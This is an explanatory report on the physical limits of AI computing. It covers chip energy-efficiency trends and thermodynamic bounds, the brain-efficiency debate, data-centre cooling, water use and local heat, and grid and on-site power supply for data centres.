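The figure of 10 erasures per operation is the weaker of Forethought's assumptions. In the layout that Ho's team used, an 8-bit multiplier has 64 AND gates and 56 adders, which together produce about 176 intermediate bits. An ordinary circuit overwrites each of these bits separately, so it would reach about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule if each erasure released no more heat than the Landauer limit. Getting down to 10 erasures would require undoing the intermediate steps, as Bennett's method does for a whole computation. Forethought describes 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule as a ballpark for non-reversible computing, but a machine could reach it only by working reversibly inside each operation. The figure is better treated as an upper limit for any computer that erases its inputs.

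### How fast chips have improved

From 1946 to 2000, the number of operations that computers performed per joule doubled about every 1.5 years, a trend known as Koomey's law. Since then the doubling has taken about 2.7 years, according to figures that Ho's team cite. AI chips have improved faster than that, doubling their efficiency every two years according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

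Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, found nearly the same pace in Nvidia's data-centre chips. The energy for a trillion 16-bit operations fell from 14.14 joules on the P100 of 2016 to 0.44 on the B200 of 2024. Their fitted trend shows energy falling by 31 percent a year, or FLOP per joule rising by 45 percent a year. When they rated each chip on the shortest numbers it supports, the energy fell by 42 percent a year. Over eight years, the second trend leads to energy use four times lower than the first, about what one would expect from shortening numbers from 16 bits to 4.

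*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance per watt in Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, rose 29.3-fold between 2017 and 2025. This inflates the trend because it compares 16-bit arithmetic on the oldest chip with 8-bit arithmetic on the newest. If both use 16 bits, the gain is about 14.6-fold, or 40 percent a year. On that 16-bit basis, efficiency rose 4.9-fold between the 2017 and 2021 models, only about 6 percent between the 2021 and 2023 models, and 2.8-fold between the 2023 and 2025 models.

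The efficiency gap between formats is even wider in the newest chips. The table gives each chip's peak efficiency in trillions of FLOP per joule, calculated from the chip's own rated power.

| Chip | Year | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia P100 | 2016 | 0.07 | | |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 0.8 | | |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1.4 | | |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2.3 | | |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 2026 | | 6.7 | 13 |
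| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19 |

The Rubin figures come from Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet, which assumes 1,800 watts per GPU in some comparisons. The Maia figures come from Microsoft's *Maia 200*. Nvidia also advertises a higher 4-bit rate for Rubin, 50 × 10¹⁵ operations per second instead of 35 × 10¹⁵, but that rate depends on "sparse" data, which lets the chip skip multiplications by zero.

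Rubin is no more efficient in 16-bit arithmetic than the B200 of two years earlier, but it has improved at lower precision. It does more than four times as many operations per joule at 8 bits as at 16, while chips usually do twice as many. If the H100 did twice as many, Rubin's 8-bit efficiency is 3.4 times the H100's, a gain of 36 percent a year over four years. The long-run trend therefore continues in 8-bit arithmetic but has stalled, at least at Nvidia, in the 16-bit arithmetic that researchers have mostly used to measure it.

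AI chips cannot keep moving to shorter numbers for long. After 4 bits, only two halvings remain, to 2 bits and then 1, and some work already needs more than 4 bits. ServeTheHome reports that not all functions of Google's 2026 training chip, the TPU 8t, can use 4-bit numbers. Google says the new system offers nearly three times the computing of the previous one, Ironwood. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives 121 × 10¹⁸ operations per second for a full system of 9,600 chips using 4-bit numbers, whereas the 42.5 × 10¹⁸ for a full Ironwood system is for 8-bit numbers. ServeTheHome puts the gain in performance per watt at about twofold.

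Efficiency is also lower for a whole data center than for its chips alone. Nvidia describes a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs that would perform 1.4 × 10²¹ 4-bit operations per second, or 1.4 × 10¹³ per joule. The site has 2,500 watts for each GPU, so GPUs drawing 1,800 watts would use 72 percent of its power. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), chips in practice get less than half of a site's power, so Nvidia's figure is probably a best case.

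### How long the trend can last

If the central CMOS estimate is right, chips could become 240 times more efficient than Rubin in 4-bit arithmetic, 130 times in 16-bit and 120 times in 8-bit. At an improvement of 40 percent a year, they would reach that limit in 14 to 16 years, in the early 2040s. A limit five times higher or lower would shift the date by about five years. At 30 percent a year, the low end of the IEA's range for the past decade, reaching the limit would take 18 to 21 years. Progress would probably slow before then, because further gains would have to come from factors, such as voltage and wire length, that engineers have found hard to improve.

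Others expect efficiency gains to end much sooner. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the trend as flattening toward a CMOS floor of around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation. Rubin uses about 103 femtojoules for an 8-bit operation and about 51 for a 4-bit one, so this cannot be a floor for low-precision operations. The paper cites Ho's team among its sources for the figure, but that team's central estimate is 0.2 femtojoules at 4 bits and 3.4 at 16 bits.

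The US Department of Energy has set more ambitious goals. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) reports that the department's roadmap aims to make microelectronics 100 times more efficient within a decade and 1,000 times within two. Meeting the ten-year goal would require gains of about 58 percent a year and would use up most of the improvement still possible with CMOS. The twenty-year goal is four to eight times beyond the central CMOS estimate, so either that estimate is too low or the goal depends on devices other than CMOS.

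### Comparing chips with the brain

The human brain, a very different kind of machine from a chip, does a great deal on about 20 watts. Its power use has been measured, but nobody can count its operations directly, and published estimates of their number differ by a factor of up to 10,000.

*AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) gives a high estimate of the brain's efficiency, using about 10¹⁸ operations per second to arrive at 4 × 10¹⁶ per joule. That is about 2,000 times Rubin's 4-bit efficiency and nearly ten times the CMOS limit. Forethought puts a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 10¹⁵ per second over 30 years, which is 5 × 10¹³ per joule at 20 watts. Rubin is within a factor of three of that in 4-bit arithmetic. A low estimate of 10¹⁴ per second gives 5 × 10¹² per joule, which Rubin has already passed. The comparison is therefore of little use for judging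 how much better chips could be until it is settled what counts as an operation in the brain.

In his online essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues from physics that the brain's energy use is within a factor of about ten of the minimum for a computer of its kind, and that GPUs are within a factor of 10 to 100. He applies this to takeoff speed, arguing that if the brain is near the limit, AI that matches it will have little hardware improvement left.

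Cannell starts with the energy needed to store a bit reliably. An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. A bit stored with 0.02 electronvolts, close to the Landauer limit, is wrong almost half the time. With 0.1 electronvolts it is wrong about 1 percent of the time, and with about 1 it is dependable. Cannell then assumes that a wire needs at least about 1 electronvolt per bit for every nanometre, because a nanometre is roughly the wavelength of an electron at that energy. Sending a bit one millimetre would therefore take about 100 femtojoules, close to what real chip wires use. For all the brain's wiring, at an average of 10 bits per second, he gets about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts if the brain tolerates more noise.

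Cannell treats each synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, as a small analog multiplier. An analog signal as precise as an 8-bit number needs about 100,000 charge carriers, at roughly 0.1 electronvolts each, which adds another 0.1 to 1 watt for all the synapses together. He puts the brain's actual power at about 10 watts, around ten times his estimate.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, disputes each step of the argument. It argues that neither noise nor wiring sets a thermodynamic limit, because a machine can in principle recover most of the energy that keeps a bit reliable, and moving a bit has no minimum energy. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally has a thermodynamic minimum below 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's analog synapse needs thousands. Superconducting wires could carry signals without resistance, but they need cooling.

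Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which dissipate their signals, and conceded that he should say so each time. For those computers, his estimate is reasonable. His figure of about 1 electronvolt for a reliable bit is almost exactly the midpoint of the range that Ho's team used for a transistor switch. But calling the limit "thermodynamic" overstates it, since it holds only while computers discard the energy of their signals. According to the reply, if the brain does turn out to be hard to beat, the reason will be engineering rather than thermodynamics.

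One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that an Ethernet link sends 10 billion bits a second over 100 metres of copper for 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is a few femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well below the 100 femtojoules that Cannell's model gives for reliable signals. Another objected that measuring the brain's computation by how many operations hardware would need to imitate it makes the brain look efficient by construction, since much of the imitated activity may not be necessary for thinking.

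Cannell also forecast that GPU energy efficiency would improve less than tenfold from its 2021 level. From the A100 to Rubin, efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic rose 2.8-fold, which is consistent with his forecast. Comparing the A100's 16-bit operations with Rubin's 4-bit ones gives a 25-fold gain, which exceeds his limit unless one counts four 4-bit operations as one 16-bit operation.

The brain's clearest advantage is that it keeps its memory where it computes. Each synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it, so only the signals between nerve cells have to travel. Cannell calculates that a GPU system would use about 3,000 joules just to read every connection of a brain-sized network once across 3 centimetres, or 300 kilowatts at 100 readings a second. Chips save energy by reusing each number many times after fetching it. Computing in memory reduces the need to fetch the numbers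 at all, and it is one of the approaches that the CMOS estimate leaves out. But many brain-inspired chips are themselves digital CMOS, and *Predictive first-principles simulations* points out that their devices are still subject to that technology's limits, however closely their layout follows the brain's.

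## Removing heat from data centres, and the water it takes

Any chip, however efficient, overheats unless its heat is removed as fast as it is produced. The heat passes from the silicon into a coolant, then into the building's cooling equipment, and finally into the outside air, sometimes by evaporating water.

### Heat at the chip's surface

Heat flows out of a chip only while the chip is hotter than whatever touches it, and the flow is proportional to the difference:

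heat per square centimetre = h × (chip temperature − coolant temperature)

Silicon circuits can run at up to about 125°C, so they can't be much more than 100 degrees hotter than surroundings at room temperature. Engineers can therefore remove more heat only by raising the heat transfer coefficient, h, which depends on the coolant, how fast it moves and how much surface it touches.

Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, compared this with the heat from the densest computer they could imagine. Each of its switches is a single electron that sits in one of two wells, and moving it across the barrier between them turns the barrier's energy into heat. They began with the lowest conceivable barrier, the Landauer limit. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle then gives the smallest possible size for the switch, about 1.5 nanometres, and the shortest possible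 switching time, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. Nearly 5 × 10¹³ such switches would fit on a square centimetre. If they all switched as fast as possible, the heat would be

5 × 10¹³ switches × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules ÷ 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds ≈ 4 million watts per square centimetre

Electrons can also tunnel through a thin barrier, so a working switch needs a higher barrier. This raises the estimate to between 5 and 10 million watts per square centimetre, compared with about 6,000 for the surface of the sun.

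Zhirnov's team put the practical limit of heat removal at several hundred watts per square centimetre. They concluded that chip designers would have to choose between fitting in more switches and running them faster. Less extreme devices would also exceed that limit. *Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata*, a 2006 paper on molecular switches, calculates that devices one nanometre square, each losing a tenth of an electronvolt 100 billion times a second, would give off 160,000 watts per square centimetre.

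Cooling has improved since then. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment in which water in microscopic channels carried away 3,000 watts per square centimetre using only 0.9 watts of pumping power. That is three times what Zhirnov's team cited as the ultimate limit for cooling silicon with a flowing liquid, but their densest computer would need at least 1,600 times as much. Present chips need far less. Nvidia's H100 gives off 700 watts from about 8 square centimetres of silicon, or less than 90 watts per square centimetre.

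This limit applies to each square centimetre of silicon, so a company that reaches it can spread the same work over more chips. It then has to buy the extra chips and use more energy to move data between them. More efficient chips also help, because they do more work within the same limit.

### Why racks are moving from air to liquid

Manufacturers have packed AI servers more tightly to shorten the links between chips. The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025 and expects a further fourfold rise by 2027, when a single rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Zhang's team cite an estimate of up to 130 kilowatts for a next-generation rack, nearly 19 times the 2021 level, and projections of 500 to 600 kilowatts in the longer term.

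*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) puts the practical limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, which GPU clusters now commonly exceed. A 130-kilowatt rack needs about 11 cubic metres of air every second if the air warms by 10°C on its way through. Water that warms by the same amount can remove the same heat at about 3 litres a second, because a litre of water absorbs some 3,500 times as much heat as a litre of air.

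The most established form of liquid cooling pumps coolant through cold plates, which are hollow metal plates that sit on the chips. Some operators instead submerge whole servers in a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. Either way, the liquid only carries the heat away from the servers, and the building's cooling system still has to get rid of it.

### Towers, dry coolers and chillers

An evaporative cooling tower sprays water over pipes that hold the warm coolant. Water absorbs heat as it evaporates, so the tower can cool the coolant below the temperature of the outside air, especially where the air is dry. A dry cooler blows air over finned pipes, much like a car's radiator. It uses no water, but it can't make the coolant colder than the air. If the chips need colder coolant than either device can deliver, a chiller, a large refrigeration machine, has to cool it further, which uses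 much more electricity.

Companies often advertise "closed-loop" cooling, in which coolant circulates through sealed pipes and rarely has to be replaced. A data centre with closed-loop cooling can still use a great deal of water, because the loop may release its heat outdoors through an evaporative tower rather than a dry cooler.

Warmer coolant makes chillers unnecessary for more of the year. Zhang and colleagues simulated liquid-cooled data centres with weather records from 57 cities in 19 climate zones to find the coolant temperature at which a site could run without chillers for at least 99.5 percent of the year. They also compared both kinds of liquid cooling with a common air-cooled design.

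| Simulated result | Evaporative tower | Dry cooler |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant temperature that makes chillers unnecessary in every climate zone | 33°C | 49°C |
| Cooling energy saved compared with air cooling, at typical temperatures | 33–56% | 25–50% |
| Median PUE (total energy ÷ computing energy) | 1.083 | 1.075 |
| Water used on site per kWh of computing | 0.38–2.63 litres | none |

Only Abu Dhabi needed coolant a degree warmer than these thresholds. In about three-quarters of the combinations of climate and coolant temperature that Zhang's team simulated, the dry cooler used less energy than the tower, because the tower's spray pumps ran constantly while the dry cooler's fans could often turn slowly. In hot places with cool coolant, saving water does take more electricity, as engineers usually assume.

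Nvidia says its Rubin racks can take water at 45°C. Dry coolers could supply water at that temperature without chillers almost all year on 77 percent of the world's land, according to a simulation. But transistors leak more current when they are hot, so warm coolant makes the servers draw more power. With evaporative towers, total electricity use was lowest with coolant at 31°C in Hong Kong and 21°C in San Francisco. A site can therefore lower its PUE while using more electricity. These results are based on one set of experiments with current GPUs, and Zhang's team consider it unclear whether Rubin's power draw stays constant at 45°C.

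### How much water evaporation takes

Evaporating one litre of water carries off about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat. A 1 GW site gives off 24 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day, so cooling it by evaporation alone would take

24 million kWh ÷ 0.68 kWh per litre ≈ 35 million litres a day

That would fill about 14 Olympic swimming pools, and it works out to roughly 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour.

Real sites can use more or less water than this. In cool weather, much of the heat leaves as warm air and less water evaporates. In a desert, the tower also has to cool the hot air it draws in, and any running chiller adds its own heat to the load. This is why the simulated figures in the table run from 0.38 to 2.63 litres. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, estimates that a 150 MW site could consume about 340,000 gallons (1.3 million litres) a day, a quarter of what it would need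 if evaporation removed all its heat.

Operators can also run a tower dry for most of the year and turn on the spray only in hot weather. When Zhang's team set the spray to start at 1°C, the median water use was 1.2 litres per kilowatt-hour. Starting it at 20°C cut this to 0.37 litres, and at 30°C to 0.03 litres.

The remaining water demand falls on the hottest days, when the rest of the town also uses more water. Pipes and treatment plants have to meet demand on the busiest day of the year, and *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a paper on data centres and public water systems, treats this peak capacity as the real bottleneck. Dry cooling avoids this bottleneck but needs extra electricity on the same hot days, when the grid is also under strain.

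### What data centres actually use

Some published totals measure the water that data centres withdraw, and others measure the water they consume. Koomey, in *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, defines withdrawal as all the water a site takes from any source, and consumption as the part it does not return, mostly because it evaporates. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, a Pacific Institute brief by Cooley and Shimabuku (2026), reports that a typical data centre consumes 74 percent of the water it withdraws. Withdrawals range from 270 gallons (about 1,000 litres) to 3.9 million gallons (about 15 million litres) a day.

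Most power stations use water too. Coal, gas and nuclear plants evaporate it to cool their steam, and hydroelectric reservoirs lose it from their surfaces. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government laboratory, gives the most widely cited US estimates of water use both at data centres and at power stations. It estimates that data centres consumed 66 billion litres on site in 2023, and that the power stations supplying them consumed about 12 times as much, or some 800 billion litres. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, gives the laboratory's on-site figure for 2014 as 21.2 billion litres and its projection for the largest operators alone as 60 to 124 billion in 2028.

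Shehabi's team calculated these figures from equipment and climate data, not from water meter readings. The laboratory's 2026 update, by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, revises the electricity estimates but omits water. The consultancy Rystad Energy estimates in *Tech Thirst* that data centres worldwide consumed 222 billion litres of water for cooling in 2025. It expects 644 billion by 2030 in its central case and 388 billion if operators save water aggressively. The 2025 figure comes to just under half a litre per kilowatt-hour, close to the US average.

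Operators report very different levels of water use. Google consumed 10.9 billion gallons (41 billion litres) in 2025, up 34 percent in a year, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Its electricity demand rose 37 percent, so its water use per kilowatt-hour barely fell. Amazon reported 2.5 billion gallons. TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year* puts this at 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour, compared with 1.15 for Google, and attributes Amazon's low figure partly to cooling with air 90 percent of the time.

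Part of that gap may come from how operators report water use. Koomey found that some report withdrawal, some report consumption and some don't specify, and he had to work out Google's figure from its withdrawals. Seven of the 20 largest operators publish no such figure. Amazon Web Services paid for his study, which ranks Amazon lowest in water use, although he and his co-authors kept control of the analysis.

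### How serious the totals are

Google points out that US data centres use less than 1 percent of the water that Americans put on their lawns. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argues in *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) that new cooling systems need little or no water, and that the much larger amount power stations use deserves more attention.

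Critics mostly accept that the national share is small, but they object to water use in particular places, where wells or pipes may already be at their limit. In The Dalles, a small, drought-prone town in Oregon, Google's data centres used 355 million gallons in 2021, or 29 percent of the city's consumption. By 2025 they used about 550 million gallons, nearly 40 percent, according to the University of Colorado's *Thirst for Data* (2026). Zhang's team cite a group of data centres in Iowa that used 6 percent of its district's water in one month while OpenAI was training GPT-4 there.

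Google also pays for projects that restore water elsewhere. Its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) puts the water restored in 2025 at 7.7 billion gallons across 97 watersheds, equal to 78 percent of the company's freshwater consumption. These projects improve Google's overall water balance, but they help a particular town only if they are in the same watershed.

Counting power-station water makes the totals much larger, but an operator can reduce that water use by buying different electricity, since wind and solar farms use almost no water. Reservoir evaporation is harder to assign, because a reservoir that also supplies farms and cities would lose the water anyway. Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici of Harvard treat cooling water and power-station water as separate problems (Harvard's Salata Institute, *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers*, 2026). This seems right, because the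 two often draw on different rivers and different people could reduce them.

### Warming around data centres

Dry cooling saves water by putting all the heat straight into the air. An evaporative cooling tower puts much of it into water vapour, which releases the heat only when it condenses, often far away. Sites that use dry cooling may therefore warm the surrounding area more.

David Sailor and two colleagues at Arizona State University made the first direct measurements of this effect. Between June and October 2025 they drove cars with fast temperature sensors around four data centres near Phoenix, which ranged from 36 to 169 MW and relied mainly on air for cooling. They used several cars at once to compare the air upwind and downwind of a site, and recorded the wind with portable weather stations. ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports that the downwind air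 was warmer by 1.3 to 1.6°F (0.7 to 0.9°C) on average and by up to 4°F (2.2°C). The team could detect the effect up to a third of a mile (about half a kilometre) from the edge of a site.

Comparing both sides at once rules out changes in the weather as the cause. It doesn't fully separate the servers' heat from that of sunlit roofs and car parks, which also drifts downwind. But the exhaust left the cooling equipment 8 to 14°C hotter than the surrounding air, and a 100 MW data centre on 20 hectares would give off 500 watts per square metre, about half as much as full midday sun. Waste heat is therefore a plausible main cause of the warming this close to the site. Four sites in one desert city are a small sample, and Sailor's team plan to measure in more kinds of weather.

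*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026) reported much larger and more distant effects, using NASA satellite measurements of land surface temperature from 2004 to 2024 at 500-metre resolution. The study started with 8,472 data centres outside dense urban areas and compared the temperature when each one opened with the average of the preceding years. The land was 2.07°C warmer on average, and between 0.3 and 9.1°C warmer at individual sites. The study found a rise of 1°C as far as 4.5 kilometres away and some effect out to 10 kilometres. Up to 343 million people live within that distance of the data centres.

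The study has a serious confounder, because building a data centre replaces fields with roofs and paving that get much hotter in the sun. Marinoni's team did not compare their sites with new warehouses or shopping centres, which would have shown how much warming any large building causes. Andy Masley, who writes a blog on AI and the environment, calculated that if paving is 20°C hotter than grass, paving a tenth of the ground in one satellite pixel would raise the pixel's average temperature by 2°C.

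Masley also checked whether waste heat could explain the observed warming. If all the heat from a 100 MW site went into the ground within 1.6 kilometres, it would supply about 12.5 watts per square metre, but keeping the ground 1.5°C warmer takes at least 15. He estimated that only 2 to 5 percent of the heat would reach the ground, enough to explain 1 to 3 percent of the warming.

The sites in the study were also smaller than that, mostly 10 to 20 MW according to *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (Judge, 2026). Spread over a circle with a radius of 4.5 kilometres, 15 MW is about 0.24 watts per square metre, about a fortieth of what it would take to warm the ground by 1°C even if none of the heat escaped. Judge writes for the Uptime Institute, a data-centre industry body with an interest in the answer, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

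Masley is puzzled that temperatures in the data jump in the month a data centre opens, since construction should warm the land gradually beforehand. Waste heat doesn't explain the jump either, because operators fill a new building with servers over months or years. He suspects the recorded opening dates are unreliable.

Surface temperature is also a poor guide to what people feel, because a roof can be far hotter than the air above it. The Phoenix measurements are therefore better evidence of the harm to neighbours, and they show a smaller effect over a much shorter distance. Nobody has published similar measurements around a 1 GW campus, which would give off six times as much heat as the largest site in Phoenix.

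### Where the limits apply

Neither water nor local heat comes close to limiting the total amount of computing. If data centres drew a terawatt, 18 times their present average, and were cooled entirely by evaporation, they would use about 13 cubic kilometres of water a year. Supplying them from power stations that used as much water per unit of electricity as today's US average would add about 40 more. The total would be a little over 1 percent of the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres people now withdraw each year for all purposes.

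Operators could also avoid most of this water use with dry cooling. In Zhang's simulations, the PUE of dry-cooled sites ran from 1.07 in the best combination of climate and coolant temperature to 1.19 in the worst. Even the worst case would reduce the computing that a given power supply could support by only about a tenth. Older buildings designed for air cooling would be harder to convert, since they would need new pipes and often new servers.

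Water and heat restrict where companies can build data centres. A town with a small water system may be unable to serve a large evaporative site at any price. A dry-cooled site uses more electricity on hot afternoons and needs to be some distance from the nearest homes. These limits favour cool climates, coasts and open land, if a grid connection is available. Moving a site away from a town protects nearby residents, but its heat still enters the atmosphere and adds to the warming of the planet.

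## What the record shows about power supply for data centres

In many places, developers now find it harder to get electricity than to find a cool, open site with no close neighbours. The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, or 108 GW on average, which is about twice what they used in 2025 and around 3 percent of the world's electricity demand. AI-focused sites, whose consumption grew about three times as fast as the total for all data centres in 2025, account for about two-thirds of the projected increase. Power stations would have to generate over 1,000 TWh to meet this demand because some electricity is lost in the grid, which probably explains why both figures circulate.

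### Counting servers

The IEA projects data centres' electricity use from the number of servers that manufacturers have shipped and expect to ship. It estimates how many will be running each year, then multiplies by the electricity each one uses and by the overhead of the building. Accelerators affect the result most because they draw the most power. In the Base Case, the IEA's central projection, yearly accelerator shipments reach 2.2 times their 2025 level by 2030. Companies would then be installing about 20 GW of AI servers a year, not counting the power for cooling.

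Other cases cover slower adoption of AI, greater energy savings and faster growth. The faster-growth case, Lift-Off, assumes that factories and regulators resolve the present shortages. In the 2025 edition, consumption tripled by 2030 under Lift-Off and more than doubled in the Base Case. A year later, the IEA left the Base Case almost unchanged, although companies had raised their investment and announced many more projects. It also moved the near-term part of Lift-Off closer to the Base Case. More investment does not quickly produce more of the scarce equipment. Analysts estimate that factories can make enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside AI chips, for at most 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, and a new chip factory takes about two years to start up. The IEA sees more potential for consumption to exceed expectations after 2030.

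Chip sales are already running ahead of the Base Case. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Chips gain about 40 percent in efficiency a year, so the power needed to run each quarter's chips has grown about 1.8-fold a year. The IEA's 2.2-fold rise in the number of chips over five years is only 17 percent a year. Each new chip tends to draw more power than the last, but that explains only part of the gap. If sales keep growing at this rate for even two more years, the Base Case will probably prove too low, unless many of the chips sit idle for lack of electricity.

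Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab use much the same method for the United States. They project that data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 percent of the country's electricity, up from 192 TWh and 4.7 percent in 2024. This is hard to reconcile with the IEA's world total, because if both were right, consumption by data centres outside the United States would grow by only about 5 percent a year. Part of the difference may be that Smith's team do not model limits on power supply, so they assume every server shipped will have power.

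The largest unknown in the 2030 projection is how heavily servers will be used. The projection assumes that servers answering users' requests run at 20 percent of capacity on average, and that idle AI servers draw 20 percent of their rated power. Raising both figures to 30 percent adds 133 TWh to the 2030 total. Retiring AI chips after four years instead of five removes 59 TWh. If all the uncertainties push in the same direction, the total could be as low as 521 TWh or as high as 843 TWh.

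### Waiting for a connection

According to IEA figures, most of the infrastructure that supplies a data centre with electricity takes longer to put in place than the data centre itself. The figure for transmission lines dates from 2025.

| What a project may need | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years |
| New transmission lines | 4–8 years in advanced economies |
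| Grid connection | up to 5–10 years in many places |

Before connecting a large customer or power plant, a grid operator studies how it would change power flows across the network and which lines or substations need strengthening first. These studies are backlogged. The median US power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*. The article attributes part of the delay to first-come, first-served queues, which leave valuable projects stuck behind less important ones. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, new sites wait up to seven years for power.

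The queues also contain many projects that nobody will build. The Texas queue grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Engineers must study each request, so speculative projects delay serious ones. Some grid operators now ask for larger deposits, set tighter deadlines and connect projects in order of readiness.

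Transformers, which change the voltage between the power lines and the site, are also scarce. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* puts the wait at four to five years, up from 24 to 30 months before the AI build-out. The IEA gives an average of two to three years. Large custom-built units may account for the difference. The NYU article also reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data-centre capacity planned for 2026 was facing delay or cancellation.

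Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025 to their highest level in 25 years. US buyers ordered about 54 GW, a little over 40 percent of the world total, which implies about 130 GW worldwide. The leading manufacturers can build 50 to 60 GW a year. Data centres explain only part of the rise. Analysts could trace about a tenth of the US orders directly to them, but another 24 GW went to states with large or fast-growing data-centre demand. Some buyers also order early because they fear long waits, and this lengthens the queue. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are expanding production, and the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia has returned to the US market, according to Sonal Patel (2026), *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*.

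### Gas, solar and batteries on site

Some developers avoid the connection queue by generating their own electricity, mostly from gas. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of gas generators at data centres by 2030, mainly in the United States. These would serve about 9 to 20 GW of demand, because a site that relies on its own turbines needs 30 to 70 percent more capacity than it uses.

A data centre that runs on its own turbines needs spares because turbines break down and need maintenance. Suppose a 1 GW data centre runs on ten turbines of 100 MW, each available 95 percent of the time. If the turbines fail independently, all ten would work at once only 60 percent of the time. With sixteen, at least ten would be working for all but about three minutes a year. A break in the single pipeline feeding them would still stop them all.

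The spare turbines make the electricity expensive. The IEA estimates that on-site power in the United States costs roughly $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour if turbines are available 85 percent of the time. Large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. Demand from AI training can also change faster than turbines can respond. The load of one group of training servers jumped from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second, while a typical gas turbine derived from a jet engine takes about a minute to change its output by half its capacity. Batteries have to cover the difference.

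Construction has been slow. Satellite images of 63 planned plants totalling 50 GW showed construction or site preparation on about a tenth of the capacity in February 2025 and about a quarter a year later, including finished plants. *Powering the Digital Economy* (Kauf, 2026) gives a total of 47 GW for planned on-site gas projects in the United States, while the data company Cleanview counts about 73 GW, according to Particle News. The IEA's projection for 2030 is well below both figures.

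Solar panels with batteries can power a data centre without turbines or a grid connection. Casey Handmer, a physicist whose company, Terraform Industries, develops synthetic fuel made with solar power, estimated the requirements in *China is killing the US on energy*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. In Texas, he said, panels produce about a quarter of their rated output on average, so a steady 1 MW takes 4 MW of panels. Getting through the worst winter weeks with 99.99 percent reliability takes about 10 MW of panels, on 10 acres, and batteries that hold a day's consumption. At that rate, a 5 GW site would cover 50,000 acres, or about 200 square kilometres. Patel cited an estimate that backup generators supplying a tenth of the electricity could cut the number of panels by 60 percent.

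Handmer puts the cost of the land at hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with about $250 billion for the chips. At Patel's figure of a dollar per watt installed, 50 GW of panels would cost $50 billion, a fifth of the cost of the chips, not including batteries. Handmer thinks installation could become far cheaper, but his company's business depends on that.

In the same 2025 interview, he predicted that most data centres starting construction by 2027 would run mainly on solar power. So far, however, gas dominates the plans for on-site generation. *Powering Intelligence*, an EPRI study by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, finds that gas is also the cheapest way to meet most of the new demand under current US policy. EPRI's 2024 analysis included more wind and solar, but Congress has since cut many of the tax credits that favoured them.

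### Using less at the peak

A grid needs enough power stations for its busiest hours, and many of them stand partly idle for the rest of the year. If data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent by partly shutting down at those peaks, the US grid could recover 76 GW of spare capacity, according to a figure Ostrovsky cites. That cut equals about 22 hours a year at full load. The estimate covers only generating capacity, and a site would still need lines and transformers that can carry its full load for the rest of the year.

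Ostrovsky adds that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. Their customers expect uninterrupted service, and grid rules have seldom rewarded customers for being willing to go without power. The IEA now recommends faster connections for data centres that agree to reduce demand when the grid is short of power. Jesse Jenkins, an energy engineer at Princeton, told the energy podcast Volts that the default assumption is still to build gas plants.

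### Local refusals

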